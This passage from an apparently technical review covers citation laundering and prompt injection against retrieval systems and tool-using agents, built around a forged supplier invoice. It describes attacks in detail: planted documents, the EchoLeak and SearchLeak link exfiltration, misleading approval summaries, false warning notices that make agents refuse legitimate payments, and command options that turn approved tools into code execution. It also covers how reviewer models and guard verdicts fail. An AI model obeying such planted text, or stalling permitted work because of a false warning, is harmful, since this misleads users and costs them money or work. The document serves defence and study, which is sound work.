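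The table only partly supports Guo's conclusion that vulnerability follows a model's tendency to cite. A model that never cites cannot launder a citation, and Qwen2-VL-2B, which almost never cited, was nearly immune. Among the other five models, however, the rank correlation between the table's first column and laundering under the hybrid attack is exactly zero. Gemma cited the trusted source less often than three of the other models before the attack but laundered far more often than any of them during it. Guo describes Gemma as the model most inclined to follow instructions, which could be a better explanation.

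On HotpotQA, three of the models gave the chosen false answer and cited the chosen source on 11% to 13% of questions without any attack, perhaps because some questions have only two plausible answers and the false one is an easy mistake. Qwen3-8B's laundering rate of 19% under the hybrid attack was therefore only six percentage points above its rate without the attack.

### Measuring which source determined the answer

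A false answer beside a trusted source does not prove that the attacker's document caused it. To test this, Guo removes one source at a time and measures how much the model's answer changes. If Q is the question and S the set of sources, the influence of source i is

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big)$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of possible answers with every source present, and the second gives them with source i missing. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Guo adds it up over the answer and leaves out the citation markers. For an answer that cites source b, the causal citation gap is

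$$\text{CCG} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

The gap is zero when the cited source had the most influence and positive when another source had more.

In an invented example, a clerk asks a language model whether Harrow Print has changed its bank account. The model reads a contract, an entry in the supplier register and a forged letter, and gives "yes" a probability of 90%.

| Source removed | Probability of "yes" without it | Influence |
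|---|---:|---:|
| S1, the contract | 93% | 0.006 |
| S2, the supplier register | 92% | 0.003 |
| S3, the forged letter | 10% | 1.758 |

For the letter, the calculation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.758. If the model answers "yes" and cites the register, the gap is 1.758 − 0.003 = 1.755, and readers can't tell from the citation that the letter had far more influence on the answer. If it cites the letter, the gap is zero.

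By this measure, Guo confirmed that the attacker's document was the main influence in 8 of the 13 laundered answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA with the direct instruction, and in 5 of 13 with the hybrid attack. The confirmed laundering rate for the hybrid attack is 5%, compared with 13% in the earlier table. In 7 of the other 8 hybrid cases, the trusted source that the model cited had the most influence, and Guo counts those citations as honest.

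That label is doubtful, because the formula measures how much an answer changes but not in which direction. Suppose the model gave "yes" a probability of 60%, which fell to 20% without the forged letter and rose to 95% without the register. The letter's influence would be 0.38 and the register's 0.56. If the model then answered "yes" and cited the register, the gap would be zero even though the register was evidence for "no". Something similar may have happened in Guo's tests, where the trusted sources supported the correct answer. Guo's explanation is that the model made real use of the trusted source when the attacker's text resembled ordinary reference material.

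A narrower measure avoids this problem by looking only at how much less likely the false answer becomes when a source is removed. Guo applied it to 20 successful attacks of each of five kinds, and the attacker's document had the largest effect every time. On average, removing that document made the false answer roughly 50 to 120 times less likely. The paper's claim that the malicious source was the cause "in every measured case" is based on these tests, which did not include the hybrid attack.

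The higher rate of 13% may matter more to the clerk, because a false number beside a contract that does not contain it is misleading whichever document influenced the model more. The lower rate matters more to an investigator who wants to find and remove the document responsible.

### Support and cause

A support check tests whether the cited document backs up the claim, using only those two texts. A causal check determines which document led the model to make the claim, which requires running the model again. The two checks can give different results, as these four possible answers to the clerk's question about bank details show.

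| Answer | Does the cited source support it? | Did the cited source determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| False number from an email, cited to the contract | No | No |
| Correct number from an old invoice, cited to a contract that also contains it | Yes | No |
| False number from a forged notice, cited to that notice | Yes | Yes |
| Number the model made up, cited to the contract | No | No source did |

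The second answer is harmless, and the clerk can verify it from the contract. The third passes both checks although the number is false. The fourth might pass a causal check, because removing any of the sources would change little and the gap would be close to zero.

An accurate support check would reject a laundered claim, which is by definition one that the cited source does not support. Guo argues that support checking is fundamentally unable to stop laundering, because it reads only the cited source and the attacker's text is somewhere else. But Guo's own checker, a language model with strict criteria, rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers from the hybrid attack. It also rejected 29 of 49 citations when there was no attack, which would make it unusable.

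Many of these errors involved sentences that only say where information came from and make no factual claim. Ignoring such sentences would help the attacker, whose added sentence has much the same form. The questions may also have contributed, because neither source fully supports an answer that combines the two. A better checker, or simpler questions such as asking for an account number, might give fewer false alarms.

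*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a system for identifying the document behind a false answer, which a support check cannot do. When a user reports a wrong answer, RAGOrigin runs the model on batches of stored texts, starting with those most similar to the question, to see whether the error returns. It stops once enough batches give a different answer. It then scores each text it examined on its similarity to the question, its relevance in meaning and its effect on the wrong answer, and separates the texts that probably caused the error from the rest.

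Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks on seven datasets, the largest containing 16.7 million texts, and reported high accuracy. RAGOrigin works without access to the model's internals, but it relies on a user noticing the error, and a reassuring citation makes that less likely.

### Removing the source behind a false answer

Before the user sees an answer, Guo's defence calculates the influence of each source and flags the answer if its causal citation gap is above a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the gap across answers given without an attack, and it was zero for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA. For a flagged answer, the system removes the most influential source and has the model answer again.

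Against the direct instruction, the defence caught 10 of 13 laundered answers and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the answers with citations. Laundering fell from 13% to 3%. Against the hybrid attack, it caught 6 of 13 and wrongly flagged 15.2%, and laundering fell to 7%. The model's accuracy on questions with no attack did not change. When the defence flagged an answer and removed a source, the correct answer came back in about 40% of cases.

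The check runs the model once with every source present and once with each source removed, so three sources take four runs and ten would take eleven. A faster version sometimes needs only three runs, but it caught 6 of the 13 laundered answers that the direct instruction produced.

Guo also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker quotes the trusted document's opening sentence in the malicious text, which gives the trusted document more real influence over the answer. The share of false answers fell from 68% to 59%, but laundering without the defence rose from 13% to 21%. The defence caught 43% of the laundered answers, almost the same proportion as before. That left laundering at 12%, close to the 13% that the original attack achieved with no defence.

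The method also worked poorly on models that cite more. Even without an attack, the answers of Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often cited a source other than the most influential one. A threshold high enough to allow for this detected no attacks, and a threshold of zero wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers. Guo did not test an attacker with two documents. If both contained the same false number, removing either would leave the other in place, so each might appear to have little influence.

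*CiteShade* is a single-author preprint, and its figures are imprecise because each comes from only 100 questions. A laundering rate of 13%, for example, represents 13 answers. The tests used small models and no commercial products. Guo read 22 of the laundered answers and confirmed that all of them asserted the false claim, but nobody independent repeated the check. The evidence is enough to show that a model can give a false answer from one document while citing another, but the rates may not carry over to larger models or other systems.

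### Sources that anyone can publish

An attacker can avoid most of these difficulties by planting content that a model will cite correctly. The attacker then doesn't need to control the marker, and both kinds of check will accept the result, but the attacker still has to publish the content somewhere the system will look.

In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) measured how easily outsiders could publish on the sites that AI search products cite. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, on 20 questions about each of nine Japanese and five American political parties. They asked each model every question five times, for a total of 4,200 answers. They sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be to publish there, and classed sites where people can post freely, such as Reddit, X and personal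 blogs, as low-barrier sources.

About 61% to 63% of the citations for Japanese parties were to the party's own website, compared with 27% to 44% for American parties, so a larger share of the American citations went to other publishers. Low-barrier sources made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese ones. They made up 7.2% of GPT-5's citations on Japanese parties.

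According to the paper's abstract, low-barrier sources account for about 30% of citations, but among these figures only Gemini's for American parties is close to that. GPT-5's share for American parties was at most 7.9%, because the party's own site, the media and other organisations, and academic and government sites account for 92.1%. A user's exposure therefore depends heavily on which product they use.

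Mochizuki and colleagues also compared the wording of the answers with the cited pages. Low-barrier sources were more common among the citations that resembled the answer least. The models may have relied on these sources less or cited them more carelessly, and similarity alone can't distinguish the two. The study included no attacks. Three of its four authors work for QueryLift, a company in Tokyo, and the answers date from September 2025, so newer products may choose their sources differently.

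Stoner describes his own attack on live products. He bought a web domain for about $12 and posted a press release announcing that he had won the world championship of 6 Nimmt!, a card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He then added the victory to the game's Wikipedia article and cited the press release. The work took about 20 minutes. When he asked several chatbots who the champion was, they named him.

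A reader or a model would see two sources that agreed, but Stoner had written both. A check of whether the cited source supported the claim would pass, because the Wikipedia article contained the claim and cited a page that confirmed it. The false entry stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until he published his account, then disappeared within minutes.

A BBC journalist ran a similar test by publishing an article on his own website that called him a champion hot-dog eater. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day, but Claude did not.

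Both men chose subjects about which there was almost nothing else to find. Stoner says he picked the game partly because it had no real champion for his claim to contradict. A false claim about a major political party would have to compete with the party's own website and extensive news coverage. A false claim about a small printing firm, like one about the card game, would have much less to compete with. If Harrow Print has never published its bank details, a fraudster's page of "payment information for Harrow Print customers" could be the only result that answers the clerk's question, and the agent would be citing it accurately.

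## What safety checks can and cannot learn from these fields

A company worried about forged bank details can check the agent's reply before it reaches the bank. An output filter searches the reply for links and forbidden formats. An approval prompt shows a person the pending call. A rule-based policy tests the tool's name and arguments against written conditions. A second model reads part of the exchange and returns a verdict field, such as `allow` or `block`, that the orchestrator acts on.

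Let y be a reply, k(y) the part of it that a check reads, and e(y) the action that the software then takes. Write ok(e(y)) = 1 if that action is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A check has no basis for treating two replies differently if they look the same to it, so its approval covers the action only if

$$k(y) = k(y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{ok}(e(y)) = \mathrm{ok}(e(y'))$$

A check fails this condition if it leaves out a field that affects the action or reads a field differently from the program that acts on it. Even a check that meets the condition can be wrong, because whether an action is acceptable may depend on facts outside the reply. The same call to pay Harrow Print at 55209134 is right if the supplier has changed banks and wrong if a fraudster has changed the invoice.

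| Check | What it reads | When a pass means something |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Links and formats in the reply | The display program reads the reply the same way, and the harm would have to come through a feature the filter looks for |
| Approval prompt | A displayed description of the call | The description includes every argument that matters, the software runs exactly that call, and the person knows which values are right |
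| Rule-based policy | Tool name and arguments | The rule tests the argument that decides the outcome, using facts the attacker can't change |
| Second model | The part of the exchange it receives | That part contains the necessary evidence, the attacker can't influence the verdict, and the orchestrator reads the verdict correctly |

### A link that the filter missed

The false invoice passes an output filter because the call contains a company name, eight digits, an amount and a reference, none of which is a link or a forbidden format. Filters are better suited to catching replies that send confidential data out through a link.

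The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) shows how such a filter can fail. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public reports in *EchoLeak*. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing an employee. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, text planted in it could lead the model to write a link whose address contained confidential information.

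Microsoft's filter for removing outside links failed because Copilot's formatting notation allows more than one way to write a link, and the filter missed one that the display program accepted. The display program automatically fetched an image from the linked address, which delivered the data. A list of approved sites didn't prevent this, because a service on the list could forward the request.

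Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calls this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips such links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They did not reproduce the attack and infer some details of Copilot's design.

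One way to avoid this mismatch is to have a single program parse the reply, remove the links from the parsed result, and pass only that result to the display. The filter also has to act before the browser displays the content. In 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack on the same product's enterprise search. The filter neutralised the image in the finished reply, but the browser displayed the reply as it arrived and had already requested the image. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the attack could expose emails, calendar data and files. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

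### What an approval prompt shows

The clerk might notice the false account number if the orchestrator asks for approval before paying. In many products, though, the agent writes the description that the user approves. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack on this step called Lies-in-the-Loop. The attacker gets the agent to write a misleading summary or push the harmful part of the approval prompt out of view, so the user approves an action they have misunderstood.

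*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) used 15 language models as approvers to measure how much the source of a tool call's description matters. In one case, the user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a blind copy to the attacker without mentioning it in its description. All 15 models approved the call when they read that description, but all refused when software built the approval prompt directly from the call. Over 23 attack cases, the models refused 30% of the time when they read the agent's description and 98% of the time when they read the prompt built from the call.

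The more detailed prompt also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they read the descriptions. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real content. Without those 88, the rate would have been 2%.

Kodathala and colleagues also tested an MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question. They set up two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, that produced identical requests. No approver could have told the payments apart using only the request, and both ran after the user's side accepted.

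Even an accurate approval prompt protects only the call it describes. European payment rules therefore link a customer's approval code to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. Many agent frameworks have no such link. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms for this, and in four the arguments could change between approval and execution.

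Suppose the company's prompt is accurate and the software runs exactly what the clerk approves. The clerk sees Harrow Print Ltd, account number 55209134, 4180.00 and HP-0317. The clerk's request didn't include an account number, so they can check the digits only if they remember the old number or look it up. The prompt Kodathala and colleagues designed can also warn that a recipient is new. That warning would help more than the digits because it draws on earlier payments instead of the invoice, but it would also appear for every genuine new supplier.

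People may not read permission prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Among those who had seen at least 50 prompts, about 5% refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Blocking every command that either the tester or the reviewer refused would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

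Anthropic published these figures to support its automated reviewer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a clerk spending the company's money might be more careful than they were. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas 55209134 looks like any other account number.

### Rules on the tool and its arguments

A written rule gives the same answer on the thousandth call as on the first. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a system for running agents under such rules, treats the decision as a function of four inputs:

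$$\text{decision} = D(t, a, s, p)$$

Here t is the tool, a its arguments, s the current state of the system and p the policy. The decision is to allow the call, ask for approval or refuse it. The function has no separate input for where an argument came from, so a rule can use that information only if the state records it.

A rule that allows payments below 5,000 would allow this one. A more promising policy, which *NOMOS* (2026) gives as an example, is to send money only to known counterparties. Whether it catches the fraud depends on which field the rule checks. A rule that looks up `payee` finds Harrow Print Ltd in the supplier register and allows the payment, while one that looks up `account_number` blocks it. Either rule could seem a reasonable reading of the policy.

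*NOMOS* uses a language model to turn written policies into rules. Some candidate rules tested arguments that the tool did not have, so the system checks each rule against the tool's declared arguments before using it. The finished rules rely only on tool results and the user's messages, so the model cannot get a call approved by stating that the account is correct. But an agent often obtains an invoice through a tool, so a badly chosen rule could treat the false number in it as fact.

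Some rules can also compare values from different steps. *Sapien* (2026) describes a language for policies that carry a value from one tool call to the next. A company could use it to require that the account number in `pay_invoice` match the one returned by an earlier lookup in the supplier register. If the rule used the number from the invoice instead, the check would compare a false number with itself and pass it.

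*ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own rules, which always give the same answer for the same facts but may be wrong or incomplete. *Sapien* also lets a rule refer a question to a language model, so the result can depend on the model's answer as well as the rule.

### A verdict is also model output

A second model's verdict reaches the orchestrator as another structured field, so it raises the same questions of form, value and origin as `account_number`. Text that the second model reads can influence the verdict, and a relay that carries the verdict can rewrite it. The same is true when a model judges whether a source supports a citation. Software can also draw the wrong conclusion from an ordinary test result, as in False-Green Verification.

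Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company limits this influence. The reviewing model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward approving an action. It also removes tool results, because planted text usually enters through them. Without tool results, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a value in one or made it up.

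A payment reviewer built this way would read the clerk's request and a call containing 55209134, but not the invoice. It might block the call because the clerk never gave an account number. Anthropic's reviewer is meant to be strict about details that the agent chose itself. But a reviewer this strict would also block the correct number, 40718826, for the same reason. Giving it the invoice would not solve the problem, because the false number would match the invoice and any planted text could influence the verdict.

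The right answer here is that the reviewer has too little information, but a schema that permits only `allow` and `block` excludes it. Constrained decoding would force the model to choose one of the two, and the orchestrator could not tell that guess from a well-founded verdict.

Anthropic reports that, on coding tasks, such a reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it counts as false alarms. The reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

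The software may also misread a correct verdict. *DARWIN* (2026) compares guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and uses a different parsing rule for almost every one. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" if a text is unsafe, Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and YuFeng-XGuard uses the code `sec` for safe. If a company switched from Llama Guard to ShieldGemma but kept a program that blocks text only when it finds the word "unsafe", the program would let through text that ShieldGemma had correctly flagged.

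*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports a similar mistake in its own experiments. The researchers read a guard's verdict from the probabilities at its first token, but the guard always wrote two line breaks before the verdict. As a result, they measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocked almost everything. To catch such errors, they now check that the two possible labels account for nearly all the probability at the position they read.

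A safety check sometimes returns no verdict. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a provider's content filter suppressed 19 of one model's answers, all on attack cases. An orchestrator that treated a missing answer as no objection would have let those attacks through. Orchestrators should therefore run a call only after receiving a valid `allow`.

### False warnings that stop legitimate work

An attacker may want the check to refuse. A line on Harrow Print's invoice claiming that the bank has frozen the account could stop the agent from making a legitimate payment.

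Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this kind of attack using AgentAbstain, a benchmark of paired tasks in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. In versions where the agent should act, Xiao added a false compliance notice to text meant for the agent and left the official records unchanged. The notice stated that it came from an unverified outside source. The text reached the agent in 51 of 63 suitable pairs, and the tools discarded it in the other 12.

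The table shows the share of the 51 tasks that each agent completed without the notice but not with it. The cautious prompt added an instruction to put caution first.

| Model | Original prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious prompt told agents to look for any sign of risk, such as a warning or a hold, and to stop if they found one. It did not ask them to consider whether the sign was credible, so an attacker only had to supply a sign. With this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash went from the most resistant model to the least. It completed 96% of the tasks that contained no notice under either prompt, so a company that tested only ordinary work would have missed the problem.

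The increase for GPT-5.4 looks small partly because the cautious prompt also made it fail more tasks even without a notice, and those tasks can't count towards the rate. Among the tasks it completed without a notice, the share that the notice stopped rose from about 31% to 58%.

The wording of a warning can matter more than its substance. In seven further tasks, the agent was supposed to stop because of a legal hold on a document. DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when the text was worded as a warning, but never when it stated the facts plainly. The differences for the other two models could have been due to chance, and DeepSeek's did not recur in a second set of tasks. Still, the result suggests that an agent may stop for a false alarm worded as a warning but ignore a real problem described plainly.

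Xiao then labelled each record with the trustworthiness of its source and told the agents not to stop just because an untrusted source reported a risk. They had to look for confirmation in official records or in the content itself, and continue if they found none. With these changes, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash completed all 15 document tasks that contained the false notice, up from 27% and 13% under the cautious prompt. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of them, up from 33%.

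The improvement was less consistent on 16 publishing tasks. All three models did better than under the cautious prompt, but two completed fewer tasks than under the original prompt. GPT-5.4 fell from 50% to 38%, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 81% to 75%. GPT-5.4 also judged the final responses, including its own.

Xiao supplied the labels, and a real system would need a reliable way to produce them. The verification step may have mattered more than the label, although the study did not test them separately. Forging the label on the document tasks hardly changed how often the agents stopped, and some transcripts show the agents checking the notice against official records. When Xiao also changed those records, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, which was correct given the altered records.

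In the Harrow Print case, the agent could look for the supposed freeze in the company's own records before refusing to pay.

### What checks achieve when their assumptions hold

Some checks don't require knowing who determined a value. For example, software can check whether the call it is about to run is the one a person approved. In scripted tests by Kodathala and colleagues, attackers who changed the arguments after approval or reused an old approval always succeeded when the approval did not identify the call, and never succeeded when it was tied to the exact call.

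Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that a call in their design can run only if a person approved it or an earlier approval covers it. They assumed that the person decides from the call's values and not the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register the first device used for approvals, and that the page shows the same call that the device signs. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

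Irshad and colleagues built a similar approval prompt into a web browser and tested it on 24 scenarios with a simulated approver. Attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without the prompt, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The agent completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the prompt in place. A real approver might be less attentive than the simulated one, as the Claude Code figures suggest.

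Spending limits also work no matter who supplied the account number. The default policy in *Approve What, Exactly?* requires a new approval once an agent has taken five actions or spent $200 within ten minutes, so an attacker can't avoid the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. A limit of 5,000 a day would not stop the company from paying the fraudster 4,180, but it would stop it from paying a second false invoice for that amount the same day.

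## Validating each field before acting on it

A spending limit caps the loss from a false account number, but checking the number could prevent the loss. OWASP advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and to validate its responses before they reach other software. For the accounts clerk's company, this means checking the fields in a call to `pay_invoice` as it would check a web form from a stranger.

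That advice comes from OWASP's 2025 list of risks. OWASP (2026) announced a new list in September. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists improper output handling tenth, down from fifth, and excessive agency, the risk of giving an agent too much power, third. The two risks compound each other because an unchecked argument does more damage when the agent has more permissions.

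### Five steps for one payment

A company can check a call in five steps, each of which needs more outside knowledge than the one before.

| Step | A call it rejects | Does 55209134 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict parsing | One with two `account_number` fields | Yes |
| Schema | One with no amount, or with an extra field | Yes |
| Format | One whose account number has a mistyped digit | Yes |
| Meaning | One for more than the payment limit | Yes |
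| The company's records | One whose account doesn't belong to the named supplier | No |

Strict parsing matters because many parsers accept an object that contains the same field twice and silently keep only one value. If the checking program keeps one account number and the payment software keeps the other, the company pays an account that nobody checked.

JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, permits extra fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. The Model Context Protocol recommends this setting even for tools that take no arguments, because a schema that specifies only that the input is an object accepts an object with any fields.

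A developer can't assume that the surrounding software has enforced the schema. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) connected one model to the same schemas through six Python set-ups and ran 5,400 trials on business tasks, including reading invoices. Only 68.4% of the replies satisfied the schema. In three of the set-ups, nearly all replies did, but even these set-ups averaged between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 for correct content.

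The format step can include a checksum, a calculation that reveals most typing errors. Suppose that the bank issues only account numbers whose digits, d₁ to d₈, satisfy this invented rule:

$$9d_1 + 7d_2 + 3d_3 + d_4 + 9d_5 + 7d_6 + 3d_7 + d_8 \equiv 0 \pmod{11}$$

The weighted sum has to be a multiple of 11. Harrow Print's number, 40718826, gives 198, which is 18 × 11. Changing any one digit changes the sum by an amount that 11 does not divide, so the rule catches every single-digit mistake. It would also catch about ten in eleven numbers that a model made up at random. The fraudster's number, 55209134, gives 187, which is 17 × 11, so it passes, as does every real account number at this bank.

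A check of meaning tests whether a value suits the purpose of its argument. The amount, 4180.00, passes because it is under a limit of 5,000. If the agent also opens the invoice file, the software can check that the path is inside the invoice folder. If the agent fetches a web page, the software can check that the address is on a list of permitted sites. The false account number passes this step too, because paying an eight-digit account is not improper in itself.

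The software can detect the substitution only by checking the company's own records. It has to compare the payee and the account number as a pair, because if it only checked that 55209134 appears somewhere in the supplier register, another supplier's account number would pass. The register also needs protection. A fraudster could first write to the company to announce "new bank details", and if someone updated the register from that letter, the false payment would pass all five steps. An agent that pays invoices should therefore not be able to edit the register.

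### Writing checks that hold

Software should act on the exact value that passed its check. Suppose an agent may open only files in the `invoices` folder, and the model writes the path `invoices/march/../../payroll/salaries.csv`. The text begins with the permitted folder, but each `..` moves up one level, so the path leads to the payroll file. Ananto and colleagues test for this by converting both the path and the permitted folder to their final forms, following any links on the disk, and then checking whether the path lies inside the folder. A program that makes this check should open the converted path, because the model's original text may lead to a different file from the one it checked.

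The same rule applies to account numbers. If the checking program removes the space from "4071 8826" before looking it up, it should send the bank the number without the space.

The MCP specification also lets a server's developer have the agent's software copy an argument into the headers of the web request, where a firewall can read it without parsing the whole request. The request then contains two copies of the argument, which may differ. For example, a firewall that approves a payment based on the account number in the header protects the company only if the server pays that same account number.

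The company could follow OpenAI's advice about values its code already has by leaving out the amount as well as the account number, so that the model passes only two identifiers:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "s7k2q9",
    "purchase_order_id": "p4m8x1"
  }
}
```

The company's program would look up the account number in the supplier register and the amount in the purchase order. Planted text could still influence the choice of supplier, but the money could go only to a company already in the register. The identifiers are deliberately meaningless, in line with the specification's advice that a visible structure encourages guessing. The drawback is that someone has to enter each new supplier before the agent can pay it.

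A check also needs a way to report that it can't decide, for instance if Harrow Print is a new supplier and isn't in the register yet. A program that blocks payments only when it finds a mismatch would find none and send the money to 55209134. The software should stop when a record is missing or the register is unavailable, just as it should when a second model returns no verdict. The vLLM parser instead carried on when it did not recognise a type.

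The response to a rejected call should depend on the error. The specification recommends returning errors such as an invalid date to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. This makes little sense when the number doesn't match the supplier register, because the model may have no source for it except the invoice. The clerk should handle that case, preferably by calling Harrow Print on a telephone number the company had before the invoice arrived.

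### How many tools make these checks

Ananto and colleagues tested whether real tools reject unsuitable arguments. Their program, ToFu, sends a tool values that fit its schema but conflict with its purpose. ToFu identifies these values using the description that the tool's publisher wrote for the model, because the schema may give a file path, a web address and a database query the same type, "string".

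One of the tools they tested takes screenshots of web pages. Its description says the `url` argument is the address of "the webpage to screenshot", but the server checks only that the address is well formed. A language model reads the description and selects suitable checks from a fixed list of 74. For this argument it selected eight, including one that accepts only ordinary web addresses and one that rejects addresses on private networks. It also specified how a correct tool should handle a forbidden value, in this case by returning an error.

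ToFu then generated test values designed to break those checks. One was the address of a file on the server's own disk. The tool accepted it and returned a picture of the file. Nothing crashed and the address was valid, so only the word "webpage" showed that the tool should have refused.

In symbols, ToFu reports a possible fault in tool T when

$$V(x) \land \neg\,\mathrm{Reject}(T(x))$$

V(x) means that the value x breaks a selected check, and Reject(T(x)) means that the tool rejected it. The language model chooses the checks but does not judge the result. For a tool written in Python, ToFu can also record the files the tool opens and the addresses it contacts. These records are more direct evidence than the tool's reply.

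Choosing checks from the description was important. When the researchers ran all 74 checks on every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. But the full set also found 13 real bugs that the selected checks had missed.

The researchers started their survey with a catalogue of 13,875 records of MCP software. They kept open-source servers in Python or JavaScript that had at least ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. They got at least one successful reply from 273 of these servers, which together contained 3,405 tools. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed faults in 343 tools (10%) on 118 servers (43%).

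The share of faulty tools could be well above 10%, because many of the 3,405 tools never ran. ToFu executed only about 1,500 tools in each of three full runs. If the main result came from roughly those tools, about 23% of them were faulty.

The paper also reports a total of 253 bugs. ToFu made 508 reports, of which the researchers rejected 103 because the tool was not vulnerable and merged away 152 as duplicates. There are more faulty tools (343) than bugs because one bug in shared code can affect several tools. On one WordPress server, for instance, a single bug accounted for 13 reports. Every faulty tool has at least one bug, so each bug affects at least 343/253, or about 1.4, tools on average.

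| What the tool did | Bugs |
|---|---:|
| Returned part of its input without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Opened or wrote files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Let input create false entries in a log | 58 |
| Contacted network addresses it should have refused | 7 |
| Sent data out | 5 |
| Ran commands hidden in an argument | 3 |
| Left a temporary file behind | 1 |

The tools look less dangerous in this breakdown than in the headline numbers. Of the 253 bugs, 173 (68%) involve unsafe display or false log entries. Unsafe display matters mainly if a browser later displays the text, and false log entries matter mainly to people who rely on the log. The 64 file bugs are more worrying, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use some of them to read private files.

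The survey could also have missed faults. Among the servers that other scanners flagged and ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start properly or rejected every input before reaching the relevant code. Many servers needed passwords or outside services that the researchers did not have, so a tool connected to a real bank would probably have dropped out of the survey. ToFu could not have caught the Harrow Print fraud in any case, because a tool's description does not contain the company's supplier register.

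### Permitted commands with dangerous options

Some agents don't check a command's arguments if the command itself is on an approved list. A coding agent, for example, may search files or display a project's history without asking the user. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), a post from the security company Trail of Bits, explains why approving these commands by name gives little protection. Many of these commands have options that write a file or start another program, so an attacker who can influence the options can run code through an approved command.

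Trail of Bits demonstrated this on three popular agents, each time with a single prompt. It did not name the products because disclosure was still under way. One agent blocked the best-known dangerous options, but the researchers found two approved programs whose options it did not check. They used one to write a file and the other to run it.

Another agent offered the model a search tool instead of a command line. The model supplied only a search term, and the tool inserted it into a command. When the term looked like an option, the search program treated it as one. Developers can prevent this by inserting a standard separator before the term to mark the end of the options.

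Trail of Bits recommends sandboxing as the main defence, which means running the agent in an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. It considers lists of safe commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". A sandbox would limit the damage from a malicious search term but would do little to prevent the Harrow Print payment, because a payment tool has to be able to send money.

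Software may also approve a call because of an MCP tool's annotations, without examining the call's arguments. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, gives the example of software that automatically runs tools marked read-only and asks the user to confirm those marked destructive. The specification's rule against relying on annotations from untrusted servers matters here because a dishonest publisher could mark `pay_invoice` as read-only. Even an accurate annotation applies to the whole tool, so it is the same for a payment to 40718826 as for one to 55209134.

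### Writing rules about arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that approves or blocks each call according to its arguments. A Progent rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid the call, and lists conditions on the arguments. The system stores these conditions as JSON Schema, so a company can use the same language to describe a valid call and a permitted one. The company's rules for Harrow Print might look like this, in a simplified layout:

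```json
[
  {
    "effect": "forbid",
    "tool": "pay_invoice",
    "when": {
      "payee": { "const": "Harrow Print Ltd" },
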